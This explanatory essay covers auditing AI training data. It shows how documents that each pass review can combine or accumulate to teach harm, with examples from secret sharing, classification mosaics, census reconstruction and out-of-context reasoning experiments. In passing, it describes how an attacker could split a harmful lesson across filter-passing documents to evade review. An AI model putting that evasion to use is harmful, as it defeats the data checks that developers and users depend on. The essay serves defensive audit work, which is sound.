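# Auditing the Combined Effects of Training Documents That Each Pass Review

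## What does it mean for training documents to interact?

An audit of training data is a check on what a collection of documents will teach an AI model, or has already taught it. The usual checks judge documents one at a time. But a model learns from the whole collection, and a collection can teach something harmful even when a careful reader would pass every document in it. Finding harm of that kind takes a different sort of audit, one that considers documents together. (A training document is one unit of text that a model trains on: a web page, say, or a question with its answer, or the transcript of a conversation.)

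### How a model learns from documents

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its output depends on its parameters, or weights, which are adjustable numbers that run into the billions in a large model. A training algorithm sets the parameters by running the model on a stretch of text, measuring how badly the model predicted it (the loss), and shifting the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. It then repeats this with the next stretch.

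Developers train a model in stages, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns a broad base of information from a huge, mixed body of text over weeks or months. Fine-tuning then trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of documents, for instance to make it better at reading medical scans. Pretraining sets are far too big for people to read. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text alone.

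All these documents act on the same parameters. No document gets a compartment of its own, so a training step on one text changes the model's predictions about others. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, start from the standard approximation for the size of that change. If the model takes one small step on text u, then for some other text o

change in log p(o) ≈ η · ⟨∇ log p(o), ∇ log p(u)⟩

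The gradient ∇ log p(u) is the direction in which to move the parameters to make u more likely, η is the size of the step, and the angle brackets measure how far the directions for u and o agree. Learning u makes o more likely if the directions agree and less likely if they oppose each other.

The two texts need not look alike. With a cheap estimate of this quantity, Ren and colleagues matched English test questions to their translations in Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish about 60% of the time, on a small model. (They call the quantity an "interaction" between an update and a behaviour, which is a different thing from an interaction between two documents.)

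### How developers screen documents

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of filtering, including word lists, blacklists of web addresses, classifiers (small programs trained on labelled examples to separate acceptable from unacceptable text) and human evaluators. Many developers disclose little or nothing about their filters. The published filters most often target hateful and sexually explicit text, according to *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026).

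*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline that combines a keyword filter with a more expensive classifier to keep knowledge relevant to biological weapons out of a model. The filter sends any document with two or more blocklisted terms to the classifier, which estimates how likely the document is to be unsafe. All other documents go straight into the training set. The filter passed 91.58% of the pretraining documents, so a word search was the only review they received. Running the classifier on every document would be expensive, because a pretraining set holds at least hundreds of millions of them.

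In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic faced the same constraint. Their most accurate classifier on test documents was a capable AI model given written instructions, but it was too expensive to run over the full corpus. They instead used a much smaller model to score each document for harmfulness and dropped every document above a threshold. People reviewed only samples of the flagged documents.

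Fine-tuning sets are smaller, and the checks can be stricter. Microsoft automatically scans customers' fine-tuning data, and the whole training job fails if the scan finds harmful content above a set severity.

All of this is single-document review, meaning that a person or program accepts or rejects each document without regard to the others. It does reduce the harm it targets. The filter that Chen and colleagues chose cut their model's accuracy on questions about weapons of mass destruction from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%, with no significant loss on other tests. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes a more recent method that removes individual tokens instead of whole documents. Reviewing smaller units doesn't help if the harm comes from a combination of documents.

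There are partial exceptions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicate and near-duplicate text, which requires comparing documents with each other, though only for sameness. Microsoft tests the fine-tuned model itself for harmful responses before a customer can deploy it. This test detects the combined effect of the documents if it covers the type of harm they cause.

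### The harm score, and two ways for harm to build up

To define combined effects precisely, let S be a set of documents, and let the harm score v(S) be how often a model trained on S shows a specified unwanted behaviour. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin et al., 2026) uses the same setup, with v(S) as any measurable outcome of training on S. The score without any of the documents in question is v(∅), where ∅ is the empty set. The joint effect of S is the total change, v(S) − v(∅).

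In an invented example, the unwanted behaviour is recommending a dangerous dose when a user asks about a certain medicine. Document A is one clinic's dosage list, with the note "all figures in our standard unit", which at that clinic is the microgram. Document B is another clinic's style guide, which defines "our standard unit" as the milligram. Each document is correct at its own clinic. Suppose the model recommends a dangerous dose 2% of the time with neither document in its training set, 3% with only one of them, and 40% with both.

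The joint effect is 38 points. The separate effects are 1 point each and account for 2 of the 38. The remainder is the interaction:

v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(∅) = 40 − 3 − 3 + 2 = 36 points

The last term is added because v(A) and v(B) each include the starting 2%, so subtracting both removes it once too often. The formula also gives the difference between B's effect with A and its effect without A. Adding B raises the score by 37 points when A is already in the training set and by 1 point when A is absent, a difference of 36 points. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026) applies this calculation to training objectives instead of documents, in models that work on tables of data. There, a positive value means that one objective helps more when another is present, and a negative value means that it helps less. The consistent results in that study were mostly negative, so we can't assume that combinations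 always amplify effects.

An interaction of zero means only that the effects add up on the scale in use. For small effects, the choice of scale can decide whether there is an interaction at all. If each document makes a dangerous answer one and a half times as likely, multiplying the effects predicts a rate of 4.5% for both documents together, while adding them predicts 4%. The choice makes no practical difference when the observed figure is 40%.

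In another invented case, a fine-tuning set contains 1,000 answers about medicines, all within the safe range but near the top of it. Each document adds 0.03 points to the harm score, whatever else is in the set. Together they add 30 points, so a model that started at 2% ends at 32%. The interaction is zero because the separate effects sum exactly to the joint effect. This is accumulation, a joint effect that is the sum of many small effects, each too small to notice alone. To tell a model that scores 2.03% from one that scores 2% with even modest confidence, a tester would need about 1.7 million answers from each.

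The clinic pages and the thousand answers do comparable damage and evade single-document review equally well, but different methods will catch them. A common way to estimate the effect of a group of documents is to score each one separately and add the scores. This correctly predicts 32% for the thousand answers, but it predicts 4% for the clinic pages, when the true figure is 40%. Measuring the separate scores more carefully won't close that gap. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about influence functions, a standard tool for estimating a document's effect without retraining the model. The usual practice is to sum these estimates for a group, but they are additive only because they are first-order approximations, and the effects of actual retraining need not add up in this way.

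The formula for a single training step shows where the difference comes from. Many small updates in the same direction add up if they are all computed from the same starting point. Ren and colleagues observe something close to this when new training gradually weakens an old ability. They distinguish "collision", where a few updates do concentrated damage, from "erosion", where many individually weak conflicts build up. Filtering out the extreme updates helps against collision, whereas erosion required changing the format of the new training answers. Documents interact because training on A moves the parameters, and the gradient of B at the new location may point in a different direction. Behaviour is also not a linear function of the parameters, so a second update of the same size can have a much larger effect than the first.

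Heidari and colleagues compared a linear model, which gives every group of training examples a fixed contribution, with one that also allows for interactions between groups. When they fine-tuned a language model on factual associations, the linear model predicted about 58% of the variation in outcomes between training subsets and the interaction model about 67%, so adding up fixed contributions captured most of what the interaction model could predict. On an artificial reasoning task that they built to contain strong interactions, the interaction model's prediction error was 89% lower than the linear model's. It is hard to know in advance which of these cases an auditor's own documents resemble.

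For more than two documents, the interaction is still the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. Checking pairs is no longer enough, because if a harm appears only when three documents are all present, every pair among them has an interaction of zero. Heidari and colleagues write v(S) as a sum of single, pairwise, three-way and higher terms, and they prove that the sum needs a term of order k when answering a question takes k separate facts from k separate datasets.

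### Redundancy and order

The combined effect of two documents can also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Two documents are redundant when both together have the same effect as either one alone. Suppose a second dosage list contains an outright error and is copied onto two websites. Either copy alone raises the harm score from 2% to 20%, and both together also raise it to 20%. The interaction is 20 − 20 − 20 + 2 = −18 points.

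| How A and B combine | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each completes the other | 2% | 3% | 3% | 40% | +36 |
| Effects add | 2% | 3% | 3% | 4% | 0 |
| Redundant | 2% | 20% | 20% | 20% | −18 |

Redundancy can lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate harm, depending on the method of measurement. An auditor who adds each copy separately to a clean training set sees 18 points of harm each time and expects 36 in total, when the true total is 18. If the auditor instead removes one copy at a time from the full set, the harm doesn't change, and both copies may seem harmless. *Simfluence* (Guu, Webson and colleagues, 2023) describes a related failure in influence scores: when a hundred examples all teach one essential fact, they may split the credit so thinly that each ranks below a single example that teaches something trivial but unique.

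Two similar documents are not necessarily redundant. Heo and colleagues prove that, for classifiers, two similar examples are redundant if they have the same label but complementary if their labels differ, because the contrast between them shows the model where the boundary between classes lies.

The order of training also matters. In an illustration by Guu and colleagues, each of two examples halves the model's loss on a test question. The loss starts at 100, falls to 50 after one example and to 25 after the other, so whichever comes first appears to do twice as much, though the two are interchangeable. Order can also change the final loss. If one example halves the loss and the other subtracts 10, the loss ends at 40 when the halving comes first and at 45 when it comes second. Guu and colleagues fitted a simple model with both kinds of effect to real fine-tuning runs, and its error in predicting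 the loss was 75% lower than that of earlier methods, which assume that effects add. However, they predicted loss on single test examples, which is quite different from predicting harmful behaviour. Because order matters, a harm score strictly depends on the training procedure as well as the set of documents. Writing v(S) assumes that the order is fixed or that the score is averaged over several orders.

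Researchers have produced both accumulation and interaction in real language models, and either can happen by accident. Two honest clinics could publish the pages in the dosage example, and a web crawler could collect both. An attacker could also split a harmful lesson across pages that each pass the filter. The definitions and most of the audit methods apply to both accidents and attacks, but an attacker who knows how the audit works can choose documents to get around it.

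## Why can a reviewer who reads one document at a time miss the harm?

Even a careful reviewer with good judgement can miss a harmful combination of documents, because single-document review judges each document on its own. This limit is easy to prove, but it is harder to say how much it matters in practice, because real reviewers can do things that the proof leaves out.

### The union argument

Single-document review passes or fails each document on its own, and it accepts a collection exactly when every document in it passes. If it accepts two collections, S and T, then every document in both has passed, so it must also accept their union (everything that is in S or in T).

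The argument holds for any reviewer that judges documents one at a time, whether it is a word list, a toxicologist, or a program that knows exactly what each document would teach on its own. If collections S and T are harmless but their union is harmful, the reviewer must either accept all three or reject at least one of the harmless collections.

To keep out the pair of clinic pages, the reviewer must reject either the dosage list or the style guide every time it appears, even in fine-tuning sets that don't contain the other page. Nearly all of those rejections can be mistakes. Suppose each page appears independently in 1% of the sets a company reviews, so that both appear in one set in 10,000. A reviewer who always rejects the style guide removes it from 100 of every 10,000 sets, and 99 of those 100 don't contain the dosage list.

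To prevent the harm, a reviewer who reads one document at a time has to reject at least one document from every harmful combination that could ever occur, whereas a reviewer who sees the actual collection has to deal only with the harmful combinations in it. The first reviewer's burden grows with the number of other documents each one could be combined with.

Harm that accumulates is even harder for this reviewer to handle. In the earlier example, a thousand answers about medicines each add 0.03 points to the harm score. If the developer can tolerate a rise of 3 points, it can accept a hundred such answers but not all thousand, and a reviewer who judges each answer separately can't count them. The only safe rule would be to accept a fixed set of at most 100 of all possible answers of this kind and reject the rest, even though every one is correct.

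Officials who handle government secrets use a version of the same argument. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US security classification that first appeared as an article in 1992, calls it the "keystone principle" that nobody can divide a secret entirely into unclassified parts. In 1959 the US Atomic Energy Commission applied this idea to production and shipping records. A single record covered too little material to matter, but enough records together revealed significant totals. The commission's solution, quoted in the chapter, was to classify enough individual records that no one could work out significant totals from the rest. This works, but it means classifying many records that are harmless by themselves.

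### Why adding up risk scores does not help

Instead of passing or failing each document, a reviewer could give it a risk score and reject any collection whose total score exceeds a threshold. This would catch the thousand answers if the scores were accurate, but when documents interact, there may be no set of scores that works.

Suppose two dosage lists for the same medicine both use the phrase "our standard unit", and two style guides define the phrase differently.

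| | B1: the unit is the milligram | B2: the unit is the microgram |
|---|---|---|
| A1: figures in micrograms | 1,000 times too high | correct |
| A2: figures in milligrams | correct | 1,000 times too low |

The pairs A1B1 and A2B2 are harmful, and the pairs A1B2 and A2B1 are not. Write s for a document's score and t for the threshold. To get all four pairs right, the scores must satisfy

s(A1) + s(B1) > t and s(A2) + s(B2) > t, so the four scores total more than 2t;

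s(A1) + s(B2) ≤ t and s(A2) + s(B1) ≤ t, so the four scores total at most 2t.

No scores can do both, however the reviewer chooses them and even if some are negative. Multiplying positive risk factors also fails, because it is equivalent to adding their logarithms. Averaging fails because the average of a pair is half its sum. Scoring a collection by its riskiest document is the same as reviewing each document on its own.

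The same contradiction arises from a much more ordinary pattern than the table's two mistakes in opposite directions. Suppose both lists give their figures in micrograms and both guides define the unit as the milligram. Either list is then harmful with either guide, but the two lists together are harmless, and so are the two guides. For additive scoring to work, A1 + B1 and A2 + B2 would both have to exceed the threshold while A1 + A2 and B1 + B2 stay within it, which is impossible because both pairs of sums have the same total. Additive scoring therefore fails whenever a harm needs two different ingredients and more of one can't replace the other.

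*Classification of Compilations of Information* shows how natural it is to assume that the damage from releasing several items is the sum of the damage from releasing each one. It assigns a damage of 1 to releasing an item at the lowest level of secrecy and 0 to releasing an unclassified item, then concludes that a compilation of unclassified items can't do damage because zeros sum to zero. That follows only if damages add. It concedes in a footnote that if officials weigh risks against benefits, the risks of several items may add up while their benefits overlap, so that releasing each item looks worthwhile but releasing all of them is a mistake.

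A scoring rule can avoid the contradiction by scoring each pair of documents as well as each document. But someone then has to assess the pairs, which is no longer single-document review.

### Secret sharing

In the clinic example, a sharp reader might at least be suspicious of a dosage list that doesn't name its unit. But some harmful combinations leave no such clue in any single part for even a very good reviewer to find, as an example from cryptography shows.

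A secret bit, either 0 or 1, can be split across two pieces of paper. The first piece has the result of a fair coin toss, written as 0 or 1. The second has the same digit if the secret is 0 and the opposite digit if the secret is 1. Anyone with both pieces can recover the secret by checking whether the digits differ. This operation is called "exclusive or", or XOR.

Neither piece alone reveals anything about the secret. The first is the result of a coin toss made without reference to the secret. The second is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. If a reviewer sees that the second piece is 1, either the coin gave 0 and the secret is 1, or the coin gave 1 and the secret is 0, and the two cases are equally likely.

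If a secret of 1 means "harmful" and 0 means "harmless", a reviewer who sees only one piece is just as likely to see any given digit in either case. Any method that rejects 30% of the pieces from harmful secrets therefore also rejects 30% of the pieces from harmless ones. Neither expertise nor computing power helps, because a single piece contains no information about whether the secret is harmful.

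Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, showed how to do this with any number of pieces. A "(k, n) threshold scheme" divides the secret into n pieces. Any k of them determine the secret, but any k − 1 leave every possible value equally likely. When k is 2, the secret is the height of a straight line at x = 0, and the line's slope is chosen at random. The pieces are the line's heights at x = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Any two pieces determine the line and therefore the secret, but a single piece is consistent with one line for every possible secret.

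Shamir makes "equally likely" exact by using arithmetic modulo a prime number, which keeps only the remainder after division by that prime. With the prime 7, the secret 5 and the random slope 3, the heights at x = 1, 2 and 3 are 8, 11 and 14. Their remainders, 1, 4 and 0, are the three pieces. Someone who holds only the first piece knows that the secret plus the slope leaves a remainder of 1. The secret could be 0 with a slope of 1, 1 with a slope of 0, or 2 with a slope of 6, and each of the seven possible secrets matches exactly one slope. Because the slope was random, the first piece gives no reason to favour any of them. Someone who also holds the second piece can subtract 1 from 4 to get the slope, 3, then go back from x = 1 to x = 0 to find the secret, 1 − 3 = −2, which is 5 modulo 7. For larger k, a random curve (a polynomial of degree k − 1) replaces the line.

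In the general scheme, recovering the secret takes k pieces. If k is 10, a reviewer who studies nine pieces together learns nothing about the secret. An audit that reads documents in groups can still miss a harmful combination that is larger than the group.

### How far the limit reaches

Unlike Shamir's pieces, which are random numbers, training documents have meaning, so a harmful combination of ordinary documents will often include a part that looks odd or incomplete. A competent reviewer of the dosage list could ask for the unit to appear in full, which is much less wasteful than rejecting the page and makes it much harder for a style guide to change what a model learns from the list. Some harms may also need an ingredient that is rare and has few good uses. Rejecting that ingredient everywhere would lose almost nothing useful, so the union argument, though still true, matters much less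 in those cases. Neither remedy works for the thousand answers about medicines, because each of those is complete, correct and useful.

Reviewers can also remember what they have read. *Secure Databases* (1979) defines the security of a database over a user's whole sequence of questions. The user starts with some known facts, each answer adds to them, and security fails if they ever include a fact the user isn't permitted to know. A reviewer of training documents could likewise judge each new document together with everything already accepted for the same model. The union argument doesn't apply to such a reviewer, who can accept the dosage list for one model and the style guide for another, but reject whichever arrives second if both are meant for the same model.

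Checking each page against earlier ones has its own problems. The verdict on a page depends on the order in which pages arrive, and the reviewer must consider an enormous number of combinations. According to lecture slides on database security from the University of Waterloo, keeping a history of a user's queries takes substantial resources and fails when users collude. Reviewing training data this way has a similar weakness even without collusion. A company that reviews a customer's fine-tuning set sees the new documents, but the other half of a harmful pair may have entered the model during pretraining, among trillions of tokens that no reviewer remembers.

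Database researchers faced this problem too. *NCSC Technical Report*, a survey by Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues for the US National Computer Security Center, explains that many researchers made a "closed-world assumption", under which people draw inferences only from what is in the database. Real adversaries also use common and specialist knowledge from outside it. A pretrained model also has a great deal of knowledge from outside its fine-tuning set.

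Checking a document's source can expose an unreliable publisher, and it can prompt a reviewer to read all of one contributor's pages together. However, a rule that considers only each page's text and source still reviews one document at a time, and pages from two honest clinics would pass it.

A pattern hidden well enough from the reviewer may also be hidden from the model. A combination of documents does harm only if the model learns something from it, and learning algorithms have limits too. The standard example is parity, which extends XOR to many bits. A learner sees strings of n random bits, each labeled by whether the number of 1s in a fixed but unknown group of positions is odd or even. The learner has to work out how to predict the label.

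Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, proved that no efficient algorithm can do this if it relies only on approximate averages. The algorithm can query the fraction of all labelled strings that have some property, and the answer is correct to within a small error, but it has no access to individual strings. The true answer to any such query hardly depends on which group of positions is the hidden one. Its variance across all possible groups is at most 1/2ⁿ⁺². For 100 bits, the standard deviation is at most about 4 parts in 10 quadrillion. This is far smaller than the error in the answers, so nearly every possible group remains consistent with the answers the algorithm receives, whatever it queries.

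Ordinary training resembles this kind of learning in that a training step typically averages the gradients from a batch of texts. This gives some limited reason to hope that the best-hidden patterns are also the hardest for a model to learn, but the theorem covers only learners restricted to approximate averages. Kearns points out that an algorithm that sees individual, correctly labelled strings can learn parity efficiently by solving a system of linear equations. Language models train on particular texts and can memorise some of them. The theorem also concerns patterns spread over many bits, whereas the clinic pages are a two-part pattern. With two bits, the bound on the variance is 1/16, which is no obstacle to learning.

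More importantly, many patterns are invisible in any one document but show up in an average over many. If a thousand answers all lean slightly towards high doses, a reviewer who reads one answer can't distinguish the lean from chance, but a learning algorithm that averages over all of them can. Parity is an unusual case in which both the reviewer and the algorithm miss the pattern.

How well language models combine facts scattered across separate documents has to be tested by experiment. In *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) found that checking samples one at a time is fundamentally limited in its ability to prevent misuse of commercial services that let customers fine-tune a model.

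### Secrets, mosaics and databases

Governments and database designers faced this problem long before language models, when people were the ones combining the information. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which sets rules for classifying US national security information, requires agencies to mark which portions of a classified document are secret and which are not. It also lets officials classify a compilation of individually unclassified items if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship that meets the standard for secrecy and that the items don't reveal by themselves. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the same wording from an earlier order, and reports an instruction to US Navy classifiers to consider compilations because of the volume of data the Navy stores and transmits.

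*Classification of Compilations of Information*, which discusses still earlier rules, suggests that officials may need the exception partly because they mark each portion separately. Someone who classifies a paragraph in isolation can overlook its connection with the next one, and must then invoke the exception to correct the mistake. The chapter opposes classifying mere compilations, mainly because an adversary can also collect the items if they are unclassified. It says officials should instead find and classify the item that gives the secret away, which is good advice when such an item exists.

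When the harm comes from quantity, there may be no clear point at which it begins, and officials have to draw an arbitrary line. In the chapter's hypothetical puzzle, the location of one missile silo is unclassified, but the locations of all 500 are classified. Officials must decide whether to classify a list of 23, 498 or 499 locations.

A similar dispute reached the courts in *Taylor v. Department of the Army*, decided in 1982. A newspaper reporter had asked for the readiness ratings of all 168 of the Army's major combat units, at a time when an Army regulation described a single unit's ratings as unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release them, reasoning that different people could request the ratings one unit at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision. By then the Army had changed its regulation so that even one unit's ratings were confidential. By the union argument,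 a rule that judges each unit's ratings separately can protect the full list only in this way.

American lawyers use the term "mosaic theory" for the idea that insignificant pieces of information can become significant in combination. The name comes from a 1978 court opinion that compared intelligence work to building a mosaic out of thousands of innocuous pieces. Jaffer (2010), in *The Mosaic Theory*, calls the theory uncontroversial as a statement of fact, but it usually serves as an argument in legal disputes, for instance over withholding information.

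Pozen (2005), in *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, traced how US agencies used the mosaic theory to resist requests for government records, and found that they did so more aggressively after September 11, 2001. Pozen considers the theory "essentially valid" but criticizes agencies for applying it in ways that nobody can falsify and that invite abuse and overreach, and recommends that judges scrutinize its use more closely.

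An auditor of training data could easily fall into the same habit. Almost any document would be harmful in combination with something, so no one can disprove a reviewer's objection to a page on that ground unless the reviewer names the rest of the combination. Unlike a judge, an auditor can have such an objection tested. If someone names the combination and the unwanted behaviour, a developer can train one model with those documents and another without them, then compare the harm scores.

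In the simplest database case, an office publishes its total payroll for ten people, 600,000 dollars, and the total for everyone except the director, 480,000 dollars. Neither figure gives anyone's salary, but subtracting one from the other shows that the director earns 120,000 dollars. Ashby and colleagues distinguish two ways a collection can be more sensitive than its items. In "data association", the sensitive part is a link between different kinds of item, such as an employee's name and a salary figure. In "cardinal aggregation", the sensitivity comes from having many items of the same kind. For example, an intelligence agency may treat each entry in its telephone book as unclassified but the whole book as secret. Similarly, a report of one broken network circuit is harmless, but a list of all the broken circuits shows an attacker where the network is weakest.

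The distinction between data association and cardinal aggregation roughly matches the one between interaction and accumulation. Ashby and colleagues report that designers can control data association effectively by labelling the data and structuring the database around the sensitive links. They found no comparably effective mechanism for cardinal aggregation, and some researchers regarded cardinal aggregation policies as unsound in principle. Agencies kept these policies anyway, because staff can't do their work if every circuit report is secret. Ashby and colleagues also complain that such policies often fail to specify what they protect. The telephone book might be secret to protect the agency's total size, the staffing of particular offices, or the identity of certain employees, and each of these calls for a different rule. Auditors of training data face the same choice when they decide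 which unwanted behaviour the harm score should measure.

The United States published more than 150 billion statistics from its 2010 census, in 180 sets of tables, on the common assumption that tables reveal less than the individual records behind them. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023) combined only 34 of those sets to reconstruct individual records of people's census block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker could verify from the published data alone that every reconstructed record was correct.

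Attaching names to the records is a further, contested step. *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* (Muralidhar, 2022) disputes an earlier claim by Census Bureau researchers that they could re-identify 179 million people. It argues that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the published tables and that each would assign different identities. This objection is weaker for blocks where an attacker can verify the reconstruction, though a correct record of someone's age and sex still doesn't include their name.

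For the 2020 census, the bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds random noise to the statistics to limit how much all of them together can reveal about any one person. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* reports that the new framework defends against reconstruction-based attacks. Because the limit applies to the whole release, the bureau doesn't have to judge each table's safety separately.

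## Can a model learn something that no single document says?

Recovering individual records from census tables requires someone to combine the tables deliberately. A language model in training only adjusts its parameters to predict one text after another, yet it can learn to state a conclusion that none of the texts contains. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning when the model draws the conclusion from facts that appeared only in its training data and not in the prompt.

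Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, gives the example of asking a model who won the literature Nobel in the year Taylor Swift was born. If the model answers "Camilo José Cela" without writing anything out first, it has presumably combined two separate facts, that Swift was born in 1989 and that Cela won the prize that year. A model can also train on many observations and infer what underlies all of them. Papers from 2023 introduced and first defined the term "out-of-context reasoning", but the founding study of this inductive form is *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024). They worried that a developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training set and still leave hints to it, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

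### A hidden fact and the documents it generates

Each of their experiments starts from a hidden fact, z. The researchers generate training documents d₁, …, dₙ that depend on z without stating it, and test questions that also depend on z but take a different form. They fine-tune a model on the documents, then ask it the questions without putting any of the documents in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. If z is "City 50337 is Paris", a document might give the distance from City 50337 to Sydney, and a question might ask what people eat in City 50337.

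| Task | Hidden fact | A typical training document | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | which city each code stands for | one distance or compass direction | 25,225 |
| Coins | how biased each coin is | the result of one flip | 6,000 |
| Functions | the formula behind each name | one input and its output | 96,000 |
| Mixture of functions | which two formulas are in use | three inputs and outputs, with no name | 6,000 |
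| Parity | the values of eight variables, each 0 or 1 | whether the sum of several variables is odd or even | 32,000 |

The share of correct answers plays the part of the harm score v(S), with "reveals the hidden fact" as the unwanted behaviour.

### Five unnamed cities

The five hidden cities were Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. Treutlein and colleagues gave each city a random code and wrote 5,045 short questions and answers about it. One document puts City 50337 at 11,800 kilometres from Santiago, and another puts it north of Kinshasa. They compared each hidden city with 500 named cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away, so that no document could place it near a well-known city. They also shifted every distance at random by up to 200 kilometres and rounded it, in case the model had memorised the exact figures in pretraining.

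One such distance places the city in a ring about 500 kilometres wide around Santiago. Two rings usually cross in two places, and a third ring picks out one of them. Suppose for simplicity that there are 1,000 candidate cities and that each distance is compatible with a tenth of them, independently of the others. An ideal reasoner who guesses among the remaining candidates is right 0.1% of the time with no documents, 1% with one, 10% with two and 100% with three. Anyone who tests the documents singly will therefore see a gain of only 0.9 percentage points from each, while all three together add 99.9. Nearly all of the joint effect is interaction on this additive scale, but there is no interaction on a multiplicative scale, since each document makes the right answer ten times as likely.

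The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 ten times, with new codes and phrasings each time. When they asked the models directly to name a city, the models answered correctly 56% of the time on average. On multiple-choice questions with five options, the models put 57% probability on the right local food, even when the wrong options came from nearby countries. To answer these questions correctly, a model has to connect the code to a country and the country to its food.

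A model might often answer "Paris" because Paris is famous. For open questions, the baseline was therefore how often the model gave the same answer when asked about any of the five codes. For multiple-choice questions, it was GPT-3.5's score before fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models consistently beat both baselines.

The model had some help with the task. Every document came with an instruction explaining that the codes stood for real cities, so the model didn't have to work out that there was something to identify. The researchers also deliberately chose famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, the models answered Istanbul, even after training on distances to nearby Turkish cities. What the models learned from the documents depended partly on what they already expected. Treutlein and colleagues didn't measure how few documents would have been enough.

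### Coins, formulas and parity

In the coin task, each document is a few lines of computer code with the result of one flip. Two of the four coins are fair, one favours heads and one favours tails. The bias is 70% for half of the models and 80% for the other half. A single flip can't show which of the two biases a coin has. Even an ideal statistician needs at least 122 flips to tell them apart with 90% reliability.

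All the models preferred 80% when asked to choose between 70% and 80%, so their accuracy was only slightly above the 50% baseline. But the models trained on 80% coins preferred it more strongly, and the difference was large enough for the researchers to tell which coins a model had seen for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models. The models also exaggerated the bias, predicting heads more than 90% of the time after training on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time. The researchers don't know why, but suspect either the models' earlier training as chatbots or some undisclosed feature of OpenAI's fine-tuning service. Either way, an auditor can't assume that a slight bias in the documents will produce only a slight bias in the model.

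Results on the function task were uneven. The models could write out many of the 19 formulas, including unusual ones such as x + 883 in a follow-up experiment. They gave the definition x − 1 about 65% of the time but never gave x + 5, often answering x + 2 or x + 3 instead. (Picking one of the 19 definitions at random would be correct about 5% of the time.) They also did somewhat better than the baselines at combining functions they had only seen separately, by 6% when applying one function to another's output and by 20% when adding or subtracting outputs.

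Every formula in that task has a name that the model can associate with what it learns. Real documents that combine to do harm may not share such a label. In the mixture task, which removes the names, the models did poorly in absolute terms but still better than the baseline.

The parity task resembles secret sharing. Most of its documents don't determine the value of any variable, though in a small minority a repeated variable cancels out and reveals another's value. GPT-3.5 assigned 80% probability to the correct values, against a baseline of about 50%. The task is a small version of a problem that Kearns proved infeasible for learners that rely on approximate averages, but with only eight bits, Kearns's bound allows those averages to vary by about 3 percentage points. The experiment shows that a model can learn a pattern that is nearly invisible in single documents, but a task this small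 doesn't show that language models can find deeply hidden parities.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks that the researchers gave to both models, which excluded the functions task because of its cost. On coins, mixtures and parity, GPT-4 answered more questions about the hidden fact correctly, even though it was no better at predicting new documents like those it was trained on. How well a model fits its training documents is therefore a poor guide to what it has inferred from them. The two models may differ in more than size, however. When the researchers repeated the parity task on the open model Llama 3, the 8-billion-parameter version stated the hidden values more accurately than the 70-billion-parameter version.

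### Reading the documents is different from training on them

An obvious way to audit a batch of documents is to put them all in a model's prompt and ask what they imply. Treutlein and colleagues tried this with GPT-3.5, using 10, 100 or 200 documents relevant to each question. Prompting did worse than fine-tuning on every task. On the cities, coins and parity tasks, it was essentially no better than the baseline, and 200 documents helped little more than 10. The newer GPT-4o did better with the city documents in its prompt, but still worse than a fine-tuned model.

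A model can read 200 documents, find nothing, and still learn the hidden fact if it trains on documents like them. But the comparison favoured training, because the fine-tuned models saw thousands of relevant documents, and the researchers chose tasks that would demonstrate inductive learning and did not try to improve the prompts. They also didn't let the model reason step by step about the documents, which they leave to future work. That is a large omission, because a person with a map could find Paris from a handful of the distances, and a model that can write out its working or run code could obviously try the same. The result shows that a quick reading can miss the hidden fact, but it is little evidence about an auditor who can reason at length over a whole dataset.

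GPT-3.5 can't work out the city with 200 relevant documents in its prompt, so it is unlikely to do so by silently recalling memorised documents when someone asks. Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the models probably learn the hidden fact during fine-tuning.

### What changes inside the model

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) repeated the city and function tasks on Gemma 3, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They fine-tuned a small add-on to one layer and examined what it added to the model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. The addition pointed in almost the same direction everywhere, even on an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In effect, fine-tuning had added one fixed list of numbers, a "steering vector", to the activations. Training such a vector directly,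 with the rest of the model unchanged, worked at least as well.

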